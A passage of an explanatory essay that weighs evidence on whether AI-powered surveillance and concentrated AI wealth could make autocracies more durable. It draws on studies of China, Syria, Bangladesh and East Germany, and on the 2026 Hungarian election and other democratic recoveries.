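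The United States would be a much bigger exception. Its income per person was about $55,000 in 2018, more than twice Hungary's, and it is one of the world's oldest democracies. Treisman estimated that a democracy with its characteristics had a 0.04% chance of breaking down in a given year by Polity's definition and a 0.6% chance by Freedom House's. His estimate for Germany in 1932 was 115 times higher by Polity's definition. He warned against taking the exact figures seriously, and they varied widely by definition, with the Lexical Index giving a risk 30,000 times smaller than Freedom House's.

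Levitsky and Way, who had defended the resilience of rich democracies in 2024, concluded with Ziblatt at the start of 2026 that the United States had ceased to be a full democracy in 2025. They call its new system competitive authoritarianism, in which parties compete in real elections but the government routinely abuses its power to disadvantage its opponents. NPR (2026) reported that some other experts agree. V-Dem takes a milder view and has withdrawn only the country's status as a liberal democracy. In an interview with Gultasli, *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman said Trump had shown the inclinations of a modern autocrat but had met considerable resistance. He thought it too early to tell whether American democracy faced a severe challenge or a lasting decline.

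If Levitsky and his co-authors are right, the statistical models need revision. Suppose someone thought there was a 90% chance that the annual risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was 0.07%, Treisman's estimate using V-Dem's definition, and a 10% chance that it was 3%. A breakdown in the following year should reduce their confidence in the lower figure to about 17%. If the United States is no longer a liberal democracy but is still a democracy, the models have not failed in this way, because they estimated the risk of losing democracy altogether. Treisman's data and Brownlee and Miao's both end before 2021, so neither estimate reflects the events of 2025.

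Levitsky and Way still defend their explanation. With Ziblatt, they argue that the American opposition can still win because it can draw on independent courts, state governments, a united party and far more private money than its counterparts in Hungary or Turkey. They expect the country to alternate between a poorly functioning democracy and an unstable form of competitive authoritarianism. On this view, wealth does more to help a country regain democracy than to keep it from losing democracy. A rich country with a 2% chance of losing democracy each year and a 20% chance of regaining it would be a democracy about 91% of the time in the long run. If AI helped its autocrats hold on and cut the chance of regaining democracy to 2%, it would be a democracy only half the time.

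### Whether wealth from AI would protect democracy

Three of these studies exclude oil wealth. Przeworski and Limongi dropped the most oil-dependent countries, Brownlee and Miao subtracted oil income, and Levitsky and Way excluded states that depend on oil because such wealth doesn't spread power through society. Their rule that democracy is safe in rich countries therefore applies to those that became rich through the work and businesses of many people.

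If a few companies owned the AI systems that did most of the work, an economy could be far richer than any today and still fall outside that rule. This is an inference, because no such economy has existed. The intelligence curse concerns a government's reasons to care about its citizens, but concentrated ownership could also leave citizens without the means to resist a government that had stopped caring. If five AI companies paid most of the taxes and owned most of the media, an aspiring autocrat would have to win over or intimidate five boards of directors. The country's income per head might be $200,000, and a model based on past data would put the risk to its democracy near zero.

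The evidence on inequality is only a rough test of this idea, and the findings conflict. Treisman found no link between income inequality and democratic breakdown, while Rau and Stokes found that inequality strongly predicts democratic erosion this century. Both could be right, since Treisman counted breakdowns, including many coups, over a much longer period.

Neither finding settles the question, because ordinary measures of inequality barely reflect how many rich people there are. For example, if half the income in a country of a million people goes to 100,000 business owners and professionals, and everyone else shares the rest equally, the Gini index is 0.4 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to nearly 1. If that half goes to five people instead, the index is 0.5, even though a government could intimidate five people much more easily than 100,000.

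A better test would compare countries with similar incomes but different numbers of independent sources of money. Researchers could record the share of tax revenue that comes from the ten largest companies, the share of political donations that comes from the hundred largest donors, the number of separate owners controlling the main news outlets, and the share of national income that goes to wages. If the inference is right, democracies should erode more often as these measures show greater concentration, even while income per head rises. If income predicts survival equally well at every level of concentration, the worry is probably mistaken, at least for the levels seen so far.

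## Does digital surveillance keep dictators in power?

Dictatorships will become more common if digital surveillance makes them fall less often, even if rich democracies are safe. Surveillance could do this by making protest rarer, but fewer protests may not make a regime last longer, and a regime that lasts longer may still be far from permanent. The best evidence so far is about protest.

### What it cost to watch East Germany

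About one in 59 East Germans worked for the Stasi in some way. BStU, the German agency that looked after the Stasi's files, counts 91,015 full-time employees in 1988 and about 189,000 informers. Most of the informers watched people inside East Germany, with about 173,000 working for the counter-intelligence departments in 1989, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. At the same ratio, China would need 24 million secret police employees and informers.

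Even the Stasi could not listen to everybody. Suppose ten million people each spend an hour a day on the phone. If each agent listens for eight hours a day, the police would need 1.25 million agents, one for every eight people. If software can transcribe and search an hour of speech for one cent, the same job would cost about $37 million a year. The American think tank CNAS (2020), summarising an article by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright, points out that nobody has to pay a program to read people's messages. Governments do have to pay for the computers, but a poor dictatorship can now buy a system from abroad without first recruiting thousands of loyal agents.

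People may also resent software less than informers. The political scientist Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave students in two regions of China different information about how the state watches people. Digital surveillance damaged their trust in one another less than in-person surveillance did. This makes digital surveillance easier for a government to expand, but it could also put the ruler at risk, because people who still trust their neighbours can organise with them more easily.

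### Finding a thousand organisers

Cheap monitoring is useful only if the police can handle the false alarms. In a country of 10 million people with 1,000 protest organisers, a system that is 99% accurate will flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. If each investigation takes one officer two days, investigating everyone flagged will occupy more than 900 officers for a year.

Better detection would barely help, because only ten organisers remain undetected. A cheap second check on everyone flagged would help far more. In the table, each extra check correctly identifies 95% of the organisers still flagged and clears 99% of the innocent people still flagged.

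| Method | Organisers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| One check with perfect detection | 1,000 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two checks | about 940 | about 1,000 | 48% |
| Three checks | about 890 | about 10 | 99% |

These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes. If every check looks for phones that were near a demonstration, all of them will wrongly flag a baker whose shop is on the square where it was held. A model trained on what people say when they are afraid would also make more mistakes than these figures assume.

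Police officers used to do the second check by reading a suspect's messages and working out what he meant. Language models could do much of this reading. There is little public evidence about how police in autocracies use them, but somebody in China has at least tried to use them for censorship. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 pieces of text, with instructions for a language model to flag sensitive subjects such as corruption and Taiwan. The leak did not show who had built the system or how well it worked.

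Chinese authorities have acted on automated flags on a large scale. In Xinjiang, the police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data about residents and flag some as suspicious. According to a government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and detained another 706.

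### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

The most careful study of whether AI surveillance reduces protest is also about China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats, with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. The contracts show when the police in each prefecture (the administrative level between county and province) bought facial recognition.

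Police bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest. A year after buying the technology, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones had desk jobs. This suggests that the police were using the systems and had not bought them just to impress their superiors.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because on days when there was unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict which other prefectures would have unrest too. They then tested whether the same weather had less effect on unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

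They found that an increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. So if a spell of weather would normally have led to four extra incidents, it led to about three. When police had also bought more cameras, the effect fell by about half. Much unrest has nothing to do with the weather, so total unrest did not necessarily fall by the same proportions.

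Prefectures that buy a lot of technology might have fewer protests simply because they are better governed. But facial recognition that public banks, hospitals and schools bought made no clear difference, which counts against this explanation. The results were also similar for protests, demands and threats. This counts against news censorship as an explanation, because censorship should have affected the most sensitive events most.

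The evidence still has weaknesses. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so some other feature of the prefectures that bought the most could explain part of the result. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Dizikes (2023) reports in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that the researchers acknowledge they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

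Repression also helped the companies that sold the technology. Beraja and colleagues studied firms that won their first contract from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford summary of an earlier version of the study, reports a gain of about four commercial products and three government ones. Most of these products were small improvements rather than major inventions.

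Together, the results suggest a cycle in which unrest leads police to buy AI, their spending improves the technology, and better technology makes later unrest easier to suppress. Beraja and colleagues say this could entrench an autocracy. But they do not claim that China's stability is mainly due to AI, and the Communist Party had already ruled for 65 years when their data on unrest began. They also do not claim that China's AI industry succeeded mainly because of repression.

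### Arresting a few people instead of helping everyone

A ruler who fears protest can improve people's lives or arrest the people most likely to lead it. Arrests are usually cheaper, but he has to know whom to arrest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a ruler who can't identify his committed opponents will spend more on public services, so that moderately unhappy people have less reason to follow them. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

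Xu tested this theory on China's Golden Shield Project, which gave the police population databases, tools for monitoring the internet and, later, networks of street cameras. Counties received these systems at different times, so Xu could compare how they changed. Security spending rose by about 4% to 12% more in the counties that completed the first systems early, although some of this may have been the cost of running them. Political prisoners are a more direct measure of repression. There were on average 13 a year per 100 counties, and about 10 more in the counties that piloted the street cameras.

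The evidence that public services suffered is more mixed. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with early surveillance systems. Counties with the new cameras had about 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, but the cameras had no clear effect on the number of schoolchildren or places in welfare homes. Harvests, which Xu also counts as a sign of public investment, were smaller, but they depend on much besides the government. If the effect on services is real, it supports Drago and Laine's fear that surveillance will remove a ruler's reason to treat people well. However, services in these counties were still improving, though more slowly.

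By 2017, counties with and without the cameras had similar numbers of political prisoners. Xu suggests that the police may already have caught most dissidents, or that the dissidents had learned to hide. Surveillance had worked if the police had caught them, but its effect may last only a few years if they were hiding.

Surveillance can also affect whom a government kills. In *Repression Technology* (2020), the political scientist Anita Gohdes studied killings by the Syrian government during the civil war. The killings were more selective in places with good internet access, probably because the government could learn from what people said online, and more indiscriminate in places with little access. Her earlier paper, *Pulling the Plug* (2015), found that the Syrian government killed more people when it shut down the internet. A shutdown makes it harder for opponents to coordinate, but the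 government also loses some surveillance because it can't read their messages.

### Fear and spin

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman's *Informational Autocrats* (2019) distinguishes dictators who rule through fear, and so make their violence public, from those who manipulate information to seem competent and popular. The second kind hide their violence, because people might conclude that a popular leader would not need it. They typically control the main television channels, tolerate a few small critical newspapers, and prosecute opponents for tax evasion rather than dissent.

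In Peru in the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that a typical channel owner received about a hundred times as much as a politician, which suggests how much the government needed good coverage. Guriev and Treisman estimate in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that rulers like Fujimori made up 13% of the dictators who took power in the 1970s and 53% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who ruled mainly by fear fell from 60% to less than 10%.

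Surveillance helps both kinds of dictator. One who rules by fear wants people to notice the cameras, while one who relies on spin can use them to find a few organisers and stop them quietly. AI could also make the spin dictator's propaganda more persuasive. Beraja and colleagues describe how a state could also predict what each person will do and use individual rewards and punishments to change it. For example, it could refuse a train ticket to someone who seems likely to join a protest.

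*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that when autocracies increased their digital repression, they also tended to increase torture and political killings. This is the opposite of what we would expect if digital tools mainly helped rulers replace fear with spin. The likely reason is that better information helps governments target violence. In Egypt, for instance, the government reportedly put spyware on dissidents' phones and used the information to arrest at least 33 opposition figures.

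### Whether digital repression makes regimes last longer

Frantz and colleagues also tested whether digital repression protects autocracies. They gave each government a score for each year from 2001 to 2017 by combining six V-Dem expert ratings of how much it censors, monitors and shuts down the internet and social media. When a regime's score rose by one point, a fairly large change, the chance of any anti-government protest in the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%.

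They give Cambodia as an example. The government there blocked Facebook for a time during protests over the 2013 election, set up a "Cyber War Team" in late 2014 and took more control of telecommunications companies in late 2015. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the movement had begun to fade by July 2014, before most of these measures, and the government had also used ordinary force against it. So the example is weaker evidence than the statistics.

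The results for survival are less clear. Regimes that scored one point higher on digital repression had an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 3.7%. A drop of that size from the average would increase a regime's expected lifetime from 27 years to about 42. But this result comes from comparing countries, which may differ in other ways that keep regimes in power, and it was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues looked at changes within each regime, more digital repression made almost no difference to the risk of collapse.

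The data included only 41 collapses, too few to rule out a moderate effect. They also end in 2017, before many governments had facial recognition and before any had today's language models. The study is therefore better evidence about censorship and internet shutdowns than about AI.

What later happened to the most repressive regimes in the study gives a rough idea of how safe they were. Of the twenty with the highest average scores, five had fallen to uprisings, coups or rebels by the end of 2024 (Tunisia, Egypt, Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria), and a foreign invasion had ended a sixth, in Iraq. Not counting the invasion, these regimes have broken down at a rate of about 1.2% a year since 2000. This is much lower than the average for all autocracies, but several of the survivors, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, also have a lot of oil money.

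Protest movements have become less likely to win, though not necessarily because of surveillance. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Chenoweth thinks that governments have become better at dividing and discrediting their opponents, but that the movements have also changed. At their peak, campaigns drew an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and only 1.3% after 2010. They also relied more on marches, which social media makes easy to arrange, and less on strikes and other methods that need long preparation.

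A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that fewer governments fall, because there were more campaigns in the 2010s than in any earlier decade on record. For example, 30 campaigns with a 65% success rate would produce about 20 victories, as would 60 campaigns with a 34% success rate.

### How Bangladesh and Syria fell

Sheikh Hasina governed Bangladesh for fifteen years, and her government spent heavily on systems to intercept calls and monitor social media. In July 2024 students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of people who fought for independence. The government shut down almost all internet access for several days, and the security forces shot at crowds. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died. The protests grew anyway. Reuters reported that the army's commanders then decided not to fire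 on civilians to enforce a curfew, and on 5 August Hasina fled to India.

Surveillance may well have helped Hasina weaken the established opposition parties before then. It was much less useful against a movement that grew within weeks to include people with no record of dissent. It can also encourage resistance. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a model in which surveillance frightens people because they expect a well-informed government to repress them more. But if people also have public information, surveillance can give them a chance to coordinate and make them more willing to protest.

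Bashar al-Assad's secret police watched and tortured his opponents for decades, and he survived more than thirteen years of civil war in Syria before rebels overthrew him. They launched their offensive on 27 November 2024 from the north-west, which he did not control, and took Damascus eleven days later. Many of his soldiers were badly paid and abandoned their positions, and knowing more about their opinions would not have made them fight. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, which had rescued him before, had been weakened or were busy with other wars.

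Hasina and Assad both fell when their soldiers stopped protecting them. AI surveillance alone would probably not have saved either of them, though robot soldiers might have. Surveillance did not protect the Stasi either. As BStU notes, it had made East Germans feel that it was everywhere and almost all-powerful, yet in December 1989 ordinary citizens walked into its local offices and occupied them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call it a "panopticon bluff" when a regime benefits from people overestimating how much it can see. They accept that digital repression works in the short run, but think opponents can weaken it by exposing the bluff.

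### The same systems in democracies

Elected leaders can buy these systems too, so surveillance could also make democracies break down more often. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, a Russian surveillance system called Sfera, licence-plate readers in the United States and police vans with facial recognition in Britain. They found some of the same dangers in democracies and autocracies, such as officials using administrative records for policing and human reviewers failing to check the machine's decisions. They had expected the systems to differ greatly between the two.

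Sania and colleagues found that when several agencies and companies ran parts of a system, it could be hard to hold any of them responsible, so spreading control did not necessarily make the system safer. Dividing power over AI may therefore fail to protect democracy unless the people who share that power are accountable for how they use it.

Six cases can't show how common these problems are, or whether they lead to democratic breakdown. One of the six shows a democracy correcting a mistake. Amsterdam developed SlimmeCheck to look for errors and fraud in welfare applications, but abandoned it after it proved biased in a trial. The city had consulted welfare recipients, who objected to the system from the start and could do so without fear of arrest.

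### How far longer rule is from permanence

Even perfect surveillance would not remove every threat to a dictatorship. In Frantz and colleagues' data, about 3.8% of autocracies collapsed each year between 2001 and 2017. Protests and elections each ended about 23% of the regimes that fell, and coups ended 9%. The table below shows what would happen if surveillance eliminated some of these causes and left the others unchanged.

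| Causes that surveillance removes | Breakdown rate per year | Average lifetime | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 26 years | 2% |
| Protests | 2.9% | 34 years | 5% |
| Protests, elections and coups | 1.7% | 58 years | 18% |

A regime in the bottom row would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of lasting a thousand years. Rebels, foreign armies and reformers inside the ruling group could still bring it down. Surveillance might also help against rebels and reformers, but it would do little to stop a stronger country from invading. The regime would have to make all these dangers about 25 times rarer to have an even chance of lasting that long.

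## Can voters remove a leader who has captured the state?

Elections ended about as many autocracies as protests did in Frantz and colleagues' data, although rulers who hold elections usually try hard to make sure they win. The latest to lose one is Viktor Orbán, who governed Hungary for 16 years and, by V-Dem's measure, turned it from a liberal democracy into an electoral autocracy. He lost the election of 12 April 2026 and conceded that night.

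### How Fidesz tilted Hungarian elections

Orbán's party, Fidesz, used the two-thirds majority it won in 2010 to rewrite the electoral law. Of the 199 members of parliament, 106 now represent districts and 93 come from national party lists. The Nation's *Hungary and the End of Politics* describes how the law combined Germany's rules for drawing districts with Britain's winner-takes-all contests, which strongly favoured the largest party.

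The new method of adding up votes was more unusual. Some countries compensate a party for its losing candidates' votes by adding them to the party's national list. Hungary also compensates the winner's party. If the winner of a district gets 25,000 votes and the runner-up gets 18,000, the runner-up's party has 18,000 votes added to its list. The winner's party gets the seat and also has 6,999 votes added to its list, the votes its candidate didn't need to win.

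Fidesz also dominated the news. Before the 2026 election, the party directly or indirectly influenced about 80% of the Hungarian media market, according to an estimate cited in *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24. In villages, local party bosses had power over public-works jobs. CEPS's *Orbán’s out, Magyar’s in* (2026) mentions documented attempts to win poor people's votes with money, food, threats and drugs.

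Fidesz also prepared for defeat. It greatly expanded the list of subjects, including public finances, on which only a two-thirds majority could pass laws, so an opposition with an ordinary majority could have changed little. *Magyar’s first 100 days in office* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, explains that a Budget Council of its appointees could also veto the budget, which could have led to parliament being dissolved.

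### The result in April 2026

Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 seats, Fidesz won 52, and the far-right party Our Homeland won 6. The day after the vote, PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) gave preliminary figures of 138 seats for Tisza and 55 for Fidesz, with absentee votes still coming in. The vote shares and turnout below come from *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026), which notes that the result was almost a mirror image of the previous election.

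| Election | Winner | Winner's votes | Winner's seats | Runner-up's votes | Runner-up's seats | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 71% | 38% | 26% | 79% |

A biased electoral map can protect a ruling party from a narrow defeat and still make a heavy defeat worse. In a hypothetical two-party country, the opposition's share of the vote in each district ranges evenly from 13 points below its national share to 7 points above it. With 50% of the national vote, the opposition wins only 35% of the districts, and it needs 53% to win half of them. But with 59%, which was Tisza's share of the votes cast for the two main parties, it wins 80% of them.

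Tisza would have won without this help. If the three parties had received seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 110, a comfortable majority. But it needed 133 to amend the constitution, and it reached that number only because Orbán's rules magnified its lead.

### Why Orbán lost

Magyar was a Fidesz official before he took over Tisza, then a dormant party, in 2024. Earlier challengers had come mostly from a divided left. Magyar offered conservative voters a party whose policies were close to those they already supported, so they gave up less by switching. In Graham and Svolik's formula, this makes voters more willing to punish a leader for breaking democratic rules.

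Magyar also campaigned where Fidesz seemed safest. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes villages where people avoided discussing politics and kept their faces blank. Magyar spent a year visiting towns and villages across the country, and Tisza signs began to appear in people's windows. This resembles Kuran's account of how people discover that their neighbours share their discontent. But a secret ballot lets people act on their discontent without waiting for others, so Kuran's account explains the signs better than it explains the votes.

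Ésik seems only partly right that Orbán kept most of his supporters and was outvoted by people who had not voted before. Fidesz's share of eligible voters (its vote share multiplied by turnout) fell from about 38% in 2022 to 30%, a loss of roughly a fifth, while the main opposition's rose from 26% to 43%. Even if every additional voter had chosen Tisza, that would explain only a little over half of the opposition's gain. The rest must have come from people who used to vote for Fidesz or smaller parties.

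Many Hungarians had reasons to be angry with the government. Growth had stalled, inflation had been among the highest in the European Union, and reports of corruption were constant. Shortly before the election, a former police captain, Bence Szabó, described on camera how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit moles inside Tisza. Such scandals probably widened Orbán's defeat more than they caused it, because Fidesz had been behind in the polls since the start of the year.

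The effect of EU pressure is harder to assess. The EU had withheld billions of euros because the government had violated the rule of law, and Magyar promised to recover the money. Withholding it gave voters a practical reason to care about courts, but it also gave Orbán someone to blame, and he campaigned hard against Brussels. In 2018 the EU also began a separate procedure that could have suspended Hungary's EU voting rights, but it never suspended them.

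One election can't show how much each cause contributed. Tisza led by 16 points, so it might well have won without one or two of them.

Whether Hungarians removed an autocrat depends on the definition of autocracy. By V-Dem's standard, they ended an autocracy that had lasted since 2018. By Przeworski and Limongi's rule, Hungary counts as a democracy throughout that period because Orbán lost and left office. The election can therefore be used as evidence that voters can remove an autocrat or that rich democracies tend to survive, but not both.

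### What Magyar's government has undone

Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May. In July his majority amended the constitution to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had put in office. The same amendment let the Constitutional Court's judges choose the court's president again and allowed the court to review tax and budget laws. It also removed the Budget Council's veto and returned public finances to ordinary majority rule.

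In August parliament chose András Baka as the new president. He had headed the Supreme Court until Orbán's government cut his term short in 2011.

The government also replaced the managers of public broadcasting and created an independent council to oversee it. A new office investigates how Fidesz's allies acquired public property. By late November the government had abolished 16 foundations and, by its own account, returned assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints to state control. Prosecutors are investigating several former ministers.

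Much of the old system remains. A foundation that people close to Orbán set up in 2018 still owns hundreds of media outlets. On 24 November the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, praised the reforms but said that Hungary still lacked adequate oversight of secret surveillance and a transparent way to distribute state advertising.

Some of the government's methods resemble Orbán's. The July amendment set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which immediately removed four of the 15, including the court's president. Orbán had also used an age limit to remove judges. Amnesty International objected that the public had only five days to discuss the amendment, ČT24 reports.

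Parliament has also limited prime ministers to eight years in office and, from the next election, members of parliament to 12 years. Both limits count time already served. Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) objects that the limit on prime ministers affects only Orbán, and that the limit on members will bar half of the current Fidesz and Our Homeland members but none of Tisza's. The newspaper supports Fidesz, but OSW also says that the limit on prime ministers shuts out Orbán, and adds that the limit on members has no precedent in Europe.

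Magyar's defenders reply that officials loyal to Fidesz could otherwise have blocked everything else. That is a good argument for taking away the Budget Council's veto, but a much weaker one for deciding which opposition politicians may stand for election.

Magyar's power still has limits. According to Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar*, the Constitutional Court has struck down parts of a law on state assets, partly because the law unjustifiably restricted some investors' rights. Magyar replied that he would settle the matter within days.

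On 2 December he announced the start of work on a new constitution (Sputnik, *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution*, 2026), and he has promised a new electoral law by 2030. The electoral law will reveal a lot about his intentions, because Tisza now benefits from the rules Fidesz wrote for itself.

### Partial recoveries in Poland and Brazil

Poland's new government had far less power than Hungary's. In October 2023 the ruling Law and Justice party came first with 35% of the vote, but three opposition groups together won 248 of the 460 seats. They needed 276 to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, blocked many of their attempts to repair the courts. In 2025 another ally of Law and Justice, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency by less than two percentage points.

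Nord and colleagues nevertheless find that Poland's score for liberal democracy has risen by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 since 2022. Poland has repaired its institutions more slowly than Hungary, but its government has less opportunity to abuse its power.

President Jair Bolsonaro spent months claiming that Brazil's voting machines were open to fraud. He lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022 by 1.8 percentage points. The electoral court announced the result within hours, and several of Bolsonaro's allies accepted it.

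Bolsonaro then talked to the heads of the armed forces about ways to stay in power. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to help. Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the congress, the presidential palace and the supreme court a week after Lula took office, but the government regained control the same day. In 2025 the supreme court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. Brazil's score has risen by 0.16, a smaller rise than Poland's.

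### How Venezuela and Turkey stopped the opposition

In Venezuela, the authorities barred the most popular opposition politician, María Corina Machado, from the presidential election of July 2024. Edmundo González, a little-known former diplomat, stood in her place. The electoral council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won, but never published the results from individual polling stations.

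Opposition volunteers had collected the printed tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines. The sheets showed González with about 67% of the vote and Maduro with 30%. The courts and the army backed Maduro, the police arrested about 2,000 people, and González fled to Spain. Maduro stayed in power until American forces seized him in January 2026. His vice-president, not González, then took over.

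Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has mostly tried to choose his opponents. In 2019 the opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu won the election for mayor of Istanbul by about 13,000 votes. The electoral board cancelled the result, and he won the repeat election by about 800,000. He later became the opposition's strongest candidate for president. Turkey requires its president to have a university degree. In March 2025 İmamoğlu's university annulled his, and police arrested him the next day on corruption charges, which he denies.

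| Country and election | Could the strongest challenger stand? | Did officials publish an honest count? | Did the army and officials obey the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poland, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some plotted against it |
| Venezuela, 2024 | No | No | No |
| Turkey, due by 2028 | Not unless the courts free him and restore his degree | Not yet known | Not yet known |

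In Hungary, Poland and Brazil, officials counted the votes honestly and then obeyed the result, which is the clearest difference between these cases and those where the leader stayed in power. A large margin is neither necessary nor sufficient to remove a leader. Lula won Brazil's election by less than two points and took office, while González apparently won Venezuela's by 37 and went into exile. An unfair campaign does not separate the cases well either, since Fidesz lost in Hungary with most of the media and state money on its side.

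Whether voters can remove such a leader depends largely on whether other people let them, so those people's reasons matter. A leader and his officials are more likely to accept defeat if they can expect a tolerable life afterwards. Maduro faced drug-trafficking charges in the United States, and many of his generals had grown rich under him. Orbán could expect to remain free, at least for a while, and Hungary, as an EU member, needed the bloc's markets and money. He may also have lacked officials willing to falsify the results to hide a 16-point defeat. As Levitsky and Way argue, many would-be autocrats are weaker than they look.

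Trials held after a democracy recovers could therefore make some future leaders harder to remove. Bolsonaro's sentence should discourage officials from plotting a coup, but it also gives a future leader who has already broken the law more reason not to concede.

### How many recoveries last

At the end of 2025, before Orbán's defeat, Nord and colleagues counted 18 countries that were becoming more democratic, down from 27 in 2005. Ten of the 18 were reversing a recent decline. Among them, Brazil, Poland, Botswana, Guatemala and Lesotho began to recover before their democracies broke down, while Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored democracy soon after losing it. The other eight of the 18 were small, with a combined population of 40 million.

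V-Dem reports a 70% success rate for autocracies that begin to democratise, based on ten countries, seven of which had become democracies by 2025. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The count includes only episodes still in progress, so it leaves out earlier attempts that failed. The rate also doesn't reflect how rarely autocracies begin to democratise.

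The report also covers a less encouraging group, twenty countries that were becoming more autocratic soon after a period of democratic improvement. Fourteen of them had been democracies at some point during the episode, and about 70% of those no longer were, leaving only four.

Zambia could soon join them. In 2021 Zambians replaced President Edgar Lungu, who had harassed the opposition and the press, with Hakainde Hichilema, who won by almost a million votes. Nord and colleagues still list the country as a recovery, but say that Hichilema's government is now undoing institutions and rights and turning Zambia back into an electoral autocracy. An election can replace a leader without removing the powers he used, and his successor may use them too. It is too early to rule this out in Hungary, where the government is new.

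### The American midterms of November 2026

The United States, which V-Dem no longer classes as a liberal democracy, has had only a partial test of this, because midterm elections can't remove a president. Before the midterms, Donald Trump's administration sued states over how they ran elections, sent threatening letters to state election officials and planned to send more poll monitors, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Election Lawsuits Loom Over the Midterms* (2026).

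The most disruptive plan was a rule the Postal Service issued in August, which would have made states hand over lists of voters' names and addresses before the service delivered their mail ballots. Two federal judges, one of them appointed by Trump, blocked the rule (Wang, 2026, *GOP state officials push to revive Trump's mail voting restrictions*). The Supreme Court refused to revive it in time for the midterms.

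Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported, and at least three House districts in Florida that Republicans had redrawn to their own advantage. To win more districts, a party has to spread its supporters more thinly, so it can lose several at once in a large swing, as Orbán did. National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) projected that Democrats would have at least 54 of the 100 senators and probably more than 250 of the 435 House members.

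Trump first said he accepted the results, but soon afterwards suggested that the election had been dishonest. He offered no specific evidence, according to *Ông Trump đảo ngược lập trường, cáo buộc gian lận* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. His administration had also sued to stop Alaska from certifying its Senate election. After the Democrat won, the administration asked the court to let it withdraw the case, according to the Cato Institute's *Election Policy Roundup #34*.

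State officials counted the votes, and nobody has prevented the winners from taking their seats in January 2027. This is good evidence that American voters can still defeat a president's party. But few of the most important races were close, so disputing them would have achieved little, and nobody knows what would have happened if a few hundred votes in one state had decided control of the Senate. Twelve Republican state attorneys general are trying to revive the postal rule for 2028, when the presidency is at stake. It is also unclear how far Trump will comply if the new Congress investigates his administration or refuses to fund his policies.

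### Whether AI could have prevented these recoveries

None of these governments had the AI capabilities that the arguments for permanent rule assume. Orbán, Bolsonaro and Maduro all depended on human police, soldiers and election officials. Their cases therefore offer little direct evidence about a ruler who doesn't need such people, but they show which causes of democratic recovery AI would have to weaken.

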